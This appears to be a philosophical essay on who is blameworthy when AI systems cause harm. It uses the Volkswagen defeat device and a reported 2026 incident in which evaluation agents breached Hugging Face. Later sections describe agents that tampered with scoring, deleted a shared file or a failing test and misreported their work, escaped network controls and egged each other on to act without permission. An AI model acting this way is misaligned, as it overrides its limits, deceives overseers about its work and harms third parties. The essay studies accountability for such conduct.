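Johnson and Verdicchio lack a term for some of these cases. They suggest that a company might be malicious or negligent if it ordered an AI system that solves problems whether or not the solutions are legal. Recklessness, which they leave out, is the most likely charge, because such a company has accepted the risk of a crime without necessarily wanting one.

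Even if Volkswagen's management deliberately created a culture of fear, as Johnson and Verdicchio suggest, this does not make the fraud intentional, because intending to frighten people is not the same as intending to deceive a regulator. Management was reckless about the fraud if it saw that frightened engineers might cheat, and negligent if it should have seen this but did not.

One person can have different states of mind toward different results of the same act. When managers and engineers plan the cheat together, they mean to deceive the regulators. They cause the extra pollution knowingly but not purposely. They may have been no worse than negligent about the exhaust parts that failed in customers' cars, at least until the engineers began to suspect the cause.

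The law also treats an engineer's mistakes differently depending on what they are about. If he thinks the function is a diagnostic tool, he is mistaken about a fact and has no purpose to deceive anyone, although he may be negligent if the story was hard to believe. If he knows what the function does but thinks it is legal, the Code will not normally excuse him, though it makes an exception for someone who reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that later proved wrong.

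### Can an AI system be malicious or negligent?

Johnson and Verdicchio claim that an AI system can be neither malicious nor negligent, because both require intentionality. For malice, this follows from their view that AI systems have no intentions, because malice requires a wrongful purpose. Even if that view is wrong, humans could still be responsible. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that the law can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular purposes and still hold humans responsible.

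The claim about negligence does not follow in the same way. A manager who never considers that his engineers might cheat does not intend to deceive anyone, which is why we call him negligent and not something worse. If not intending harm ruled out negligence, no human could be negligent either.

Johnson and Verdicchio could reply that they define intentional agency as a *capacity* for intentional action. The negligent manager has this capacity, and he used it when he set the target, even though he never intended the fraud. This makes the claim more plausible, but it doesn't explain why the capacity matters. A toddler who reaches for a hot pan and a bear that raids a campsite both act intentionally, but neither is negligent, because they lack the ability to understand that they ought to be careful and to act accordingly.

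That suggests a better reason for the claim. Negligence is a failure to meet a duty of care, and only someone who can recognize and meet such a duty can have one. If AI systems cannot do this, they cannot be negligent, whether or not they have intentions.

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, similarly say that an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties. If a system that checks X-rays for tumors misses one, it fails at its task but doesn't breach a duty. It has no legal duties because no legal system recognizes AI systems as persons. Porter and colleagues say it has no moral duties because AI systems are not voluntary actors, since they "cannot choose not to act as they do". Other philosophers have instead pointed to a lack of sentience, consciousness, understanding or reasons of one's own.

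The last reason, that a model "cannot choose", is weaker than it looks. Language models refuse some requests and accept others, so the phrase presumably means that a model's computation determines what it does each time. But if the world is deterministic, our actions are determined too. The philosopher Gideon Rosen discusses this worry about humans in his 1999 notes, *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*. He observes that a sugar cube in an airtight jar is still soluble, although nothing can dissolve it there. Likewise, a thief may have the capacity not to steal even if prior causes made it certain that he would. If such capacities are enough for humans, Porter and colleagues need to explain why they are not enough for a machine.

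Beckers goes to the other extreme and counts anything an AI system does as under its control if its program is running correctly. That standard is too easy to meet to distinguish systems that have duties from those that don't. Few AI systems would be negligent under his theory, because it relies on the agent's own probabilities. A system that gave no weight to a danger would not be responsible for overlooking it.

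Lawyers also disagree about whether someone must be able to think about a duty of care in order to have one. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, describes "externalists", who hold that failing to drive as a careful driver would is enough for negligence. Their critics object that a person must be able to consider a genuine moral duty when deciding what to do. If the externalists are right, it is hard to see why a self-driving car could not drive negligently, since we can compare its driving with a careful driver's. The critics would also require the car to be able to reason about what it owes to other people on the road.

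The critics' view is better for deciding whom to blame. A smoke detector with a dead battery does worse than a careful watchman would, but blaming it would make no sense. The new ground therefore supports Johnson and Verdicchio's claim in the case of the defeat device, which could not recognize any duty. It probably also supports the claim for present AI systems, if Semler is right that they are far from understanding moral reasons and responding to them. But the claim now depends on what a system can do, and no longer on its being software. A language model can already describe what a careful engineer would check, and better evidence that such knowledge guides its conduct would weaken the case for excluding it. In her doctoral thesis, *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) likewise concludes that only humans are responsible at present, but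 that this is not a necessary truth.

### Is a person to blame for what he failed to notice?

Some philosophers doubt that even humans are to blame for negligence unless they knowingly did something wrong beforehand. Michael Zimmerman made this argument in 1997, and Rosen later defended his own version.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives an example. John presses a button, thinking it is a light switch. It starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John did not know what he was doing, so he is to blame only if he is to blame for not knowing. He may be, because he threw away the instruction booklet when he was hired. But people cannot simply decide what to believe, so we are really blaming him for throwing the booklet away. By the same reasoning, he is to blame for that only if he knew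 he should not do it. If he did not know, we have to look for an earlier mistake. The search can end only when we find something John did even though he believed at the time that he should not.

Such moments are probably rare and usually impossible to prove, so much of our ordinary blame for carelessness would be mistaken. The manager, for example, never asked how his engineers would meet the limit. If he skipped a technical briefing he knew he should attend, we can trace the blame to that decision. If he skipped it because he thought it was a waste of time, he is not to blame unless we can find an earlier act he knew was wrong. Yates (2025), in *Culpable Ignorance and Causal Deviance*, suggests a way to make tracing easier. It may be enough that the later wrong was a foreseeable result of the earlier one, even if the ignorance was not.

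Rosen's 1999 notes were less demanding than his later position. He imagines Ed, who walks onto private land without knowing it. Ed is to blame if he carelessly missed clear signs, but he had no duty to look up the boundaries at the municipal office before setting out. He is not to blame even if, unknown to him, his backpack contained a map of them. According to Rosen, Ed's blame depends on what he had a duty to find out, not on how easily he could have found it out. An expert whom others trust with an important decision can therefore be at fault for missing something very hard to discover. By this standard, a head of engine development would have to ask questions that a factory worker would not.

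Rosen also thinks that ignorance of right and wrong can be an excuse. A lord in ancient Sumer who owned slaves did something terrible, but nobody around him questioned slavery, and he would have needed to be a moral genius to see what was wrong with it. An engineer who had only worked where everyone treated emissions tests as a game might offer a similar excuse. It would not have been convincing at Volkswagen, where in 2006 an engineer described Audi's software as pure cheating.

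Criminal law is much less forgiving of such excuses, and it is not obvious why. Ferzan (2010), in *Shining the Light on Negligence*, contrasts someone who unreasonably believes that a gun is not loaded with someone who unreasonably believes that murder is not wrong, and asks why we punish them differently.

Rosen's critics think it is a mistake to search for a knowing wrong. FitzPatrick, in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, argues that people can be blameworthy for ignorance that comes from vices such as arrogance or laziness, provided they had the ability and opportunity to know better. His example is Mr. Potter, a businessman who regards his ruthless methods as acceptable competition. Neil Levy objects that Mr. Potter does not see his arrogance as a vice, so from his point of view he has no reason to correct it, and we cannot reasonably expect him to.

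George Sher goes further and allows blame even when nobody has a vice. In one of his cases, Alessandra leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. She expects to be gone for a few minutes, but a dispute about the children's behavior keeps her inside for hours. She forgets the dog, and it collapses from the heat. Most people would still blame her, even though she does nothing wrong by leaving it there at first and bears it no ill will.

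Sher thinks that someone who did not know she was acting wrongly is still responsible if she had evidence that the act was wrong, her failure to recognize this fell below the standard that applied to her, and the failure resulted from attitudes and traits that make her the person she is, according to a review of his 2009 book *Who Knew?* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The standard depends on her abilities and on what she had to notice to do her duty. In one example, Alessandra forgets a dog that she could have remembered, because of her concern for her children and her anxiety about conflict. Sher thinks her devotion to her children still connects the lapse to her, even though it is a good trait.

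Critics doubt that a causal connection is enough for responsibility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Levy objects that Alessandra's lapse reveals nothing about how much she cares, and Angela Smith would blame her only if it reflected her judgments about what matters. The meaning of "could have remembered" is also unclear. If Alessandra would have forgotten the dog on almost any day as hectic as that one, she may have lacked the ability to remember it.

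Sher's cases of simple forgetting are hard to settle, but the negligent manager's is easier. He had received a warning, he could have seen what it implied, and it was his job to do so. We can fairly expect him to have asked a question, even if he never consciously decided not to. Rosen and Zimmerman are right that we shouldn't blame people for what they had no real chance of noticing, but this does not show that blame always requires a knowing wrong. The review of Sher's book suggests that part of the disagreement may also come from our different purposes in asking who is responsible. A company deciding whether to dismiss a manager could reasonably require less awareness on his part than a court deciding whether to imprison him.

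If Rosen and Zimmerman are right, culpable negligence requires intentional agency, because it must begin with a deliberate act that the person knew was wrong. That would support Johnson and Verdicchio's claim that a system without intentions cannot be negligent. But it would also excuse many of the humans they want to hold responsible, since they expect that people may be blamed for negligence when a future AI system causes harm. Zimmerman (2022) begins his book on ignorance and responsibility with a tragedy to which many people unwittingly contributed, and people can contribute to harms caused by complicated AI systems in the same way.

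If Sher is right, careless people are easier to blame, but a lapse does not have to begin with an intention. An AI system's errors also result from its settled dispositions, yet Sher can avoid blaming it because he thinks moral demands apply only to beings who can respond to reasons. His theory therefore still depends on the ability to recognize and meet a duty.

Porter offers a way to hold people responsible for harms they could not foresee. People who decide to hand a task to an autonomous system are to blame if they were negligent, or if the purpose of using the system did not justify the risk to others. Even if they did not know what would go wrong, they could still ask whether the benefits were worth that risk.

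### Responsibility as a way to motivate people

Johnson and Verdicchio have a separate reason for holding only humans responsible. They describe responsibility as "a mechanism for motivating people to behave in particular ways", and deny that it has some mysterious metaphysical meaning. Legislators write laws to influence behavior, and moral blame puts pressure on people to act for the good of society. People who believe they are responsible are also more likely to behave responsibly. After an accident involving technology, we should therefore hold responsible those who can make another accident less likely.

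This justification appeals to the effects of holding someone responsible, unlike accounts based on desert, which look back at what the person did. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* describes the idea behind those accounts as fault that attaches to a person so that he deserves blame, and attributes part of the appeal of Kant's ethics to ideas of desert.

The forward-looking view does not require us to prove that people have free will in any deep sense, or to measure exactly how much blame each of them deserves. It also explains why we can blame people for negligence. A manager who expects to be blamed for what he fails to notice will ask more questions, and the threat of blame can have this effect even if nobody could trace his ignorance to something he did knowing it was wrong.

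But the view has trouble explaining why we should not blame the innocent. Suppose that management tricked the engineers into writing the defeat device by calling it a diagnostic tool, and that they reasonably believed it. Punishing them might still make other engineers more suspicious of their instructions and prevent future frauds. Someone who thinks punishment must be deserved can say that these engineers did nothing to deserve it. Someone who cares only about how punishment motivates people has to argue that it would do more harm than good, perhaps by making engineers afraid to write software. That may be true, but it seems the wrong reason for not punishing them.

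The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart suggested a way to combine the two views by separating the question of why a society should have a system of punishment from the question of whom it may punish. Johnson and Verdicchio could say that we hold people responsible to prevent harm, but that within this practice we should blame only those who had a culpable state of mind. This would explain why they care so much about intentions even though their justification concerns only effects.

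### Systems that respond to reward and penalty

Johnson and Verdicchio use the forward-looking view, on which responsibility is a way to change behavior, to exclude machines. This raises a further difficulty, because developers train many AI systems by rewarding some of their behavior and penalizing the rest. If penalties change how an AI system behaves, the view seems to give us a reason to hold the system responsible too.

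Johnson and Verdicchio exclude machines from responsibility because machines have no intentions and because responsibility is meant to motivate, which it can't do for machines. They treat these as a single reason, but having no intentions is different from being impossible to motivate.

Bonnie, a character in Rosen's notes, was a decent person until a virus changed her brain and made her completely selfish. She deliberately takes a taxi that had stopped for a parent with two children in the rain, and when the parent confronts her at a party, she is bored. Bonnie has intentions, but reproach has no effect on her. Johnson and Verdicchio would say that the CoinRun agent that ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level had no intentions, but rewards had changed what it did. If responsibility depends on intentions, Bonnie can bear it and the agent cannot, but the agent is the better candidate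 if responsibility depends only on whether rewards and penalties work.

The best reply is that holding someone responsible changes behavior differently from training. A manager who knows he may have to answer for a fraud can take this into account before anyone has punished him. He can apply the lesson to a scheme that no one has tried before, and he can see that the demand on him is fair. His colleagues can learn from his conviction. Training adjusts a system's internal settings according to a score. It can do this whether or not the system understands what it did wrong, and blaming the system as well would add nothing.

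People also choose what AI systems are rewarded for. A fine would deter an AI system only if its developers had trained it to avoid fines, so the effective way to improve its behavior is to put pressure on the developers and the companies that use the system. This fits Johnson and Verdicchio's principle that responsibility should go to those who can prevent harm, and it applies whether or not AI systems have intentions.

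The reply's point about anticipation may not hold for long. GLM-5.3 sometimes reasoned, before acting, about how training might reinforce what it was about to do. If such reasoning guides a model's behavior, the prospect of a penalty can influence the model before anyone applies it, much as the prospect of a trial can influence a manager. The point about developers is more secure, because it holds as long as people control how AI systems learn and where they are used.

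Even so, that point shows only that humans should bear responsibility, not that they should bear all of it. We can hold a teenager responsible for reckless driving and also blame the parents who lent him the car. To exclude AI systems on forward-looking grounds, Johnson and Verdicchio would have to show that blaming a system does no good, or that it makes the people behind the system less careful.

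## Tracing responsibility when an AI system does the designing

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the defeat device themselves, so their intentions were closely connected to what the software did. Johnson and Verdicchio expect this connection to become less direct as people delegate harder tasks to machines. They imagine a future Volkswagen that has replaced its engineers with an advanced AI system able to design software. Management tells the system to get a car through the EPA's test without making the car more expensive. The system reports success, and the car passes easily. Later the EPA discovers that the system wrote a defeat device into the car's software, though management may never have thought of cheating.

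Some people would blame the AI system, but Johnson and Verdicchio reply that holding it responsible would make no sense and do no good. They are also reluctant to blame management for everything, even though management is the only party left with intentions. They first want to know what management was thinking when it gave the system its goal, because management relied on the system.

Volkswagen's engineers objected to the defeat device several times, and an employee eventually told the California regulator about it. The AI system at the imagined company sends only one message, to report that it has finished. Managers who replace their engineers with such a system have nobody to warn them, so they have more reason to inspect the result themselves.

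### From the cheat back to a human decision

Johnson and Verdicchio do not set out their method as a list, but it comes to this:

1. Fill the three roles. Management wanted the result, the AI system chose the means, and the defeat device produced the result.
2. Set aside whatever has no intentions, which here means the AI system and the device.
3. Ask what the remaining humans wanted, knew and overlooked when they delegated the goal.
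4. Open the earlier triad that built the AI system, and ask the same questions about the people in it.
5. If a machine fills a human role there too, go back again until you reach people who made decisions.

In the story, management had hired software engineers to create an AI system for designing and manufacturing cars. Management is therefore the user in the earlier triad as well, and the engineers are the designers. Johnson and Verdicchio count the engineers' hardware and software tools as the artifacts. But they define the artifact as what the designer creates to reach the user's goal, so here it should be the AI system. This correction makes the chain easier to follow, because the AI system is then both the artifact the engineers built and the designer of the defeat device.

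Examining the earlier triad can reveal several failures. Management may have asked for a system that solves problems whether or not the solutions are legal. Or it may have asked for only legal solutions, and the engineers ignored this. The engineers may also have failed to ask whether the company would use the system for work that the law regulates. These facts affect how we judge management's later conduct. If management asked for a system limited to legal solutions and believed it had received one, telling the system to pass the test looks fairly innocent. If it knew the system had no such limits, it was at least taking a risk that the solution would be illegal.

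Johnson and Verdicchio say to trace responsibility back until reaching a triad with human users or designers. Taken literally, this rule would stop the search immediately in their own example, because management is human, and nobody would examine the engineers who built the system. A better rule, which they follow in practice, is to examine an earlier triad whenever a machine fills the role of user or designer.

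Their example also assumes that the carmaker commissioned its own AI system. Today it would probably pay for access to a general-purpose model, whose developer might never have heard of the emissions test. The carmaker would then have to explain why it chose that model, what it told the model to do and how it checked the work. The developer would have to explain how it trained and tested the model and what it told customers about the model's faults. Never having asked whether customers would use the model for regulated work would be a weak excuse, since anyone who sells a model for almost every purpose knows that some of them will.

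### A superintelligence in all three roles

Johnson and Verdicchio extend the story to an "endpoint" case, based on Bostrom's speculation about a superintelligence that sets its own goals. This system adopts the goal of passing the EPA test, works out how to do it and carries out the solution itself. It is user, designer and artifact at once, and people have become irrelevant.

Johnson and Verdicchio answer that people were still involved earlier, when they decided to design AI in a particular way and delegated operations to it. Those people might be guilty of negligence, if not malice, because they gave AI systems goals without adequately limiting what the systems could do. Johnson and Verdicchio concede that a long gap between those decisions and the harm would make it difficult to attribute responsibility, but they insist that it would still be possible, which critics dispute.

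Whether anyone was negligent depends on what counts as "adequate" boundaries. If adequate boundaries are whatever would have prevented the disaster, then any disaster proves that somebody was negligent, and negligence becomes the same as strict liability. If they are the boundaries a reasonable person would have set with the knowledge available at the time, then everyone in the chain may have been careful. An investigator using this second standard needs to find out what people knew then about how AI systems go wrong.

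The endpoint case also fits awkwardly with the idea that responsibility exists to motivate people, because blaming the designers would achieve little once machines had made humans irrelevant. Johnson and Verdicchio say they want to encourage today's designers to anticipate what their systems will do, and are not interested in the blame game that might follow among people enslaved by machines, so the case can be read as a warning to people who can still set boundaries.

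### Johnson's worm and what people can foresee

People who delegate to a learning system may say that they could not have known what it would do. Johnson rejected this excuse in 2006, in her example of the worm-planting program, which works out the best strategy for each type of computer as it goes. She thinks the program's learning makes no difference, because it "learns as it was programmed to learn". In her view, its designer and user take a risk even if they cannot foresee the consequences.

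This seems to conflict with the standard account of moral agency that Johnson adopts in the same paper, under which people are not responsible for consequences they could not foresee. But someone can foresee a risk without foreseeing the particular harm. A man who fires a rifle into a wood at night cannot know whether he will hit anyone, or whom, but he is to blame if he does. Johnson's conclusion is sound if she means that the designer and user could foresee the kind of harm but not its details.

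The worm is an easy case, though, because its purpose was bad from the start. Whoever launches it wants it to get into other people's computers, and its learning changes only how it does so. In the AI-designer case, the goal of passing an emissions test was legitimate, and the AI system introduced the wrongdoing. Management's ignorance therefore counts as risk-taking only if management had some reason to expect that a system told to pass a test might cheat.

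Specialists already had such a reason when Johnson and Verdicchio wrote. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes work from a decade earlier in which an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race, because its score rewarded the targets. Developers call this reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The imagined AI system did this when it got a dirty car to pass a test of whether cars are clean.

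### How often AI agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched on December 1, 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated over the scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

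In this test, an agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that undermines the goal, or oversteps a boundary. One agent was assigned to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

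Even a low rate matters to a company that uses agents heavily. If a model cheats with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it cheats at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Chance of cheating at least once in 10 runs | Chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% | 55% |
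| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 34% | 98% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These figures are rough because a company's own tasks will lead an agent to cheat more or less often than Gray Swan's do. But if a company gave even the best of these models a hundred similar tasks, the model would probably cheat on at least one.

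Agents also misbehave in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 sessions in which coding agents worked on real projects. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. In one session, an agent updating a set of software tests could not get one to work, so it deleted that test and then said it had updated them all. Its private reasoning mentioned the deletion. Other agents reasoned that they should not disable tests and then quietly disabled them.

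The true rates of cheating may be higher than the published ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to search its records of agents at work for cheating, and treats its results as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. Efroni avoids this problem by planting shortcuts in coding tasks, so that a program can detect whether an agent has used one.

茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, reports AISI's figures for five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks. All five tried to cheat without being prompted to, at rates from 7.8% to 14.1%. AISI does not infer that the models had a humanlike intention to deceive, which is consistent with Johnson and Verdicchio's account. It also thinks cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, not only on how capable it is. If so, the wide range in Gray Swan's results partly reflects developers' choices, and a developer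 whose model cheats in half its runs can't easily blame the state of the technology.

### Whether a company can call the cheating unforeseeable

Suppose a carmaker now gave an AI agent the instruction from Johnson and Verdicchio's story and received a defeat device. Even if the carmaker had truthfully not imagined this particular trick, it could not credibly claim that nobody could have expected the agent to cheat, because independent testers have published how often agents do. Every model in the table has cheated at least occasionally, and a manager responsible for a regulated product should know this about a tool she relies on.

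Published rates of the behavior can also change what a manager is guilty of. One who lets the agent's software go into cars without further checks may be reckless if she has seen the rates, and negligent if she has not but should have. Before anyone had measured the behavior, she could more plausibly have denied both.

Not every user of an AI agent is to blame when it cheats. A company could choose a model that rarely cheats, have engineers read the code, and measure the car's emissions on the road as well as on the dynamometer, which is how the West Virginia researchers caught the real Volkswagens. If a cheat went undetected despite all these precautions, the company would have a good argument that it had taken reasonable care. The argument would be weaker if the company had skipped the road test to save money.

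Telling the agent not to cheat is a much weaker precaution. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs with no warning and in 8.5% when given a list of forbidden behaviors and a threat of automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, however, and four cheated more after a warning. The models also searched the web for answers less often and probed the testing system more. An instruction to stay within the law is therefore worth giving but is not an adequate boundary by itself.

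Gray Swan tested agents on ordinary computer tasks, so its rates don't estimate how often an agent would write illegal engine software. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, repeats a warning that such cheating is a sign of worse behavior when more is at stake. This is plausible, but a model might also be more careful when it recognizes that the stakes are high. The rates show that a user should look for cheating, but she would need tests on her own kind of task to know how much to expect.

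A court or an investigator has to judge a decision by what people could have known when they made it, so figures from December 2026 are not evidence of who was careless in July.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a weakness in software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet, but the agents got around the controls. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

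Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible, and it published a fuller report in August. Both OpenAI documents are the company's account of its own conduct, but they contain enough detail to try the tracing procedure.

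**Filling the roles.** The people at OpenAI who commissioned the evaluation were the users. The agents were the designers, because they chose the means, and the programs they wrote were the artifacts. OpenAI wanted to find out how capable its models were, but the agents' narrower goal was to solve the tasks. An agent that gets a solution from elsewhere instead of working it out achieves that goal, but its result no longer shows how capable the model is. Volkswagen had the same problem if its management wanted a clean car but asked only for one that passed the emissions test.

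OpenAI describes the intrusion as an example of dangerous actions "that no human directed". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity, denied that the agent had gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it" (Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*). These descriptions are compatible because nobody told the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, but people gave them the goal that led them to do so.

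The agents also delegated to one another. They created an unauthorized message board, asked each other for help and divided up the work, and some abandoned their own tasks to pursue whatever might be useful to the group. When one hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems without permission, another told it to go ahead and gave it a deadline. In that exchange, agents filled the roles of both user and designer, as the superintelligence does in the endpoint case. Here, however, tracing responsibility just one step further back leads to the people who had started the evaluation.

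In their written reasoning, the agents sometimes questioned whether they had permission for what they were doing. This would be evidence of recklessness in a human engineer, but Johnson and Verdicchio would not blame the agents for it. Burgess (2026), however, argues in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* that whoever accepts a request is responsible for accepting it, and that this can include an AI agent that makes its own decisions. He would therefore hold the agent that received the order to go ahead partly responsible for obeying it. But he also gives an agent's owner the ultimate responsibility for what it does, so he too would direct the investigator to OpenAI.

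**What the users knew.** OpenAI deliberately ran the test without the safeguards that normally stop its models from attempting high-risk attacks, to measure the most the models could do. That is a sensible way to measure a dangerous ability, but it made the company more dependent on containing the agents.

The choice of tasks added to the risk. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some may have had no known solution. According to OpenAI, the agents rarely gave up, and those that reasoned longest sometimes turned to increasingly risky strategies. During the incident, 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board came from those 198. Many of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they carried on because they had read about the test online and thought the scoring would also check their method. OpenAI's version did not check it, so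 the break-in could not have improved their scores.

The most important decision was to resume the evaluations in early July. In late May an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access. On July 4 the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail, and the next day OpenAI opened a security incident. Its security team closed the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt the service before the evaluations resumed. By July 8 the agents had found new ways out. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

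OpenAI's decision to resume the evaluations was a new act of delegation, made after a warning. The people who approved it may have been negligent if they should first have asked what the agents had been doing. The team that noticed the activity in May may have been negligent if it was their job to report it and they did not. If they did report it, whoever failed to act may have been negligent. Volkswagen's supervisors approved the cheating even after engineers brought them the bad news, whereas at OpenAI the bad news apparently never reached the people who needed it. Those people are therefore less seriously at fault, but whoever organized the reporting may be seriously at fault.

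An internal research model was mainly responsible for the break-in. OpenAI had also built this model, so the company fills the human roles in both triads, as Volkswagen does in the imagined case. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating, such as searching for hidden files or the task's scoring code, became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. The training then reinforced this behavior, which may have made the model more likely to try similar things in the evaluation. Unauthorized communication between agents also increased, and OpenAI thinks this grew out of other training in which it had allowed agents to work together.

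OpenAI discovered these trends when it looked back after the incident, so its researchers may not have known about them at the time. Whether they should have looked sooner depends partly on what they could expect. NIST, the US standards agency, had studied how agents cheat on test tasks by using information they are not meant to have, and Kouremetis notes that it found cheating in only 0.3% of the records of one cybersecurity test. Given that low figure, OpenAI had some excuse for underestimating the problem. But the company knew about reward hacking and says it had invested significantly in finding and fixing it. It could reasonably claim to have been surprised by how far the agents went, but not by the cheating itself.

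There is no sign of malice. The Record reports that Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said his company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The remaining possibilities are negligence and recklessness. OpenAI's report describes the decisions to reduce the safeguards, to resume the evaluations and to train the model as it did, but does not name who made them. An outsider can therefore trace the break-in to decisions at the company, but can't yet ask what any particular person was thinking.

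## Whether a responsible human can always be found

The search for those responsible for the Hugging Face break-in led fairly quickly to decisions at one company. Johnson and Verdicchio believe such a search can always succeed. Even if a superintelligence filled every role in the triad, they say, it would be "difficult (but not impossible)" to attribute responsibility to humans. Other philosophers argue that it will sometimes be impossible, because nobody will meet the conditions for being responsible. They call this a responsibility gap.

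The two sides often mean different things by "responsibility". Someone is to blame if she did wrong and deserves reproach for it. She is answerable if she owes others an explanation of what she did and why. She has a duty to repair if she owes the victims an apology, help or compensation. A person can be responsible in one of these ways but not the others. When a toddler breaks a neighbor's vase, for example, his parents should offer to replace it even if they were watching him carefully and nobody is to blame.

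### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied it to weapons. Their reasoning comes to this:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. Some machines learn as they operate, so neither their makers nor their operators can predict or control everything they do.
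3. The machines themselves cannot be responsible.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm these machines cause.

Matthias starts with ordinary products, which an operator can control because she can learn from the manual what they will do. If she burns her house down with a candle, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that learns fits neither case, because it can work exactly as its makers intended and still do something they could not have predicted in a manual. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to the traffic in a tall building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can't simply remove such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some to improve. Matthias thinks giving up these machines is unrealistic, since simpler ones cannot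 do the same work.

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. He considers whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the aircraft itself could be responsible. The programmers may not be, since they may have warned the military that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets, and a system that learns will make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. The commanding officer would be responsible if the weapon were merely inaccurate, like artillery whose shells sometimes land in the wrong place. But if the aircraft really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it is unfair to hold the officer responsible for its choice. We could hold the aircraft responsible only if we could punish it, which would require that it be able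 to suffer.

Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them, but not mature enough to be responsible for what they do. He concludes that using the weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for each death.

This conclusion partly fills the gap that Sparrow describes. If it is wrong to use a weapon when nobody can be responsible for its killings, then we can blame an officer who knowingly uses one. He is guilty of sending out a weapon that might murder prisoners, though not of ordering their murder. We can likewise blame a commander for sending children into battle, whatever they do there.

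The first premise is also open to question. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) call the control and knowledge conditions "a red herring", because research in cognitive science shows that people find it similarly hard to understand and control their own behavior. If we hold people responsible anyway, responsibility can't require complete control. But Matthias requires only *enough* control, and someone may have enough control over her own temper without having enough over a machine that has been changing itself for months.

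### Why an earlier decision may not be a fault

Johnson and Verdicchio's reply, that the humans who designed the AI system and delegated tasks to it would be responsible for what it does, runs together two claims:

- Some human decision lies behind every harm that an AI system causes.
- Some human is to blame for every such harm.

Any harm caused by an AI system almost certainly depends on some earlier human decision, since AI systems would not exist if nobody had decided to build them. But it does not follow that a human is always to blame for the harm. Every burglary depends on an earlier decision by the burglar's parents to have a child, and nobody blames them for the burglary. A past decision makes someone blameworthy for a harm only if the decision, or the way they made it, was faulty and that fault had something to do with the harm.

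One of Matthias's examples shows how this can happen with AI. Clinics in poor rural areas with no experienced pathologist use a learning system to look for lung cancer in images of cells. Its designers know that it will sometimes be wrong, so they set it to raise false alarms rather than miss cancers, because a missed cancer is more dangerous. Suppose that they tested it properly, that the clinic explains the risk of false alarms, and that patients are on average much better off with the system. A healthy woman then receives a positive result and goes through months of fear and an unnecessary operation. People made decisions at every stage, including accepting more false alarms, but none of them decided badly.

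Johnson and Verdicchio might answer that someone should have set better boundaries. But if the designers had required stronger evidence of cancer, the system would have raised fewer false alarms and missed more cancers. Each setting harms some patients, and the designers chose the one that does less harm.

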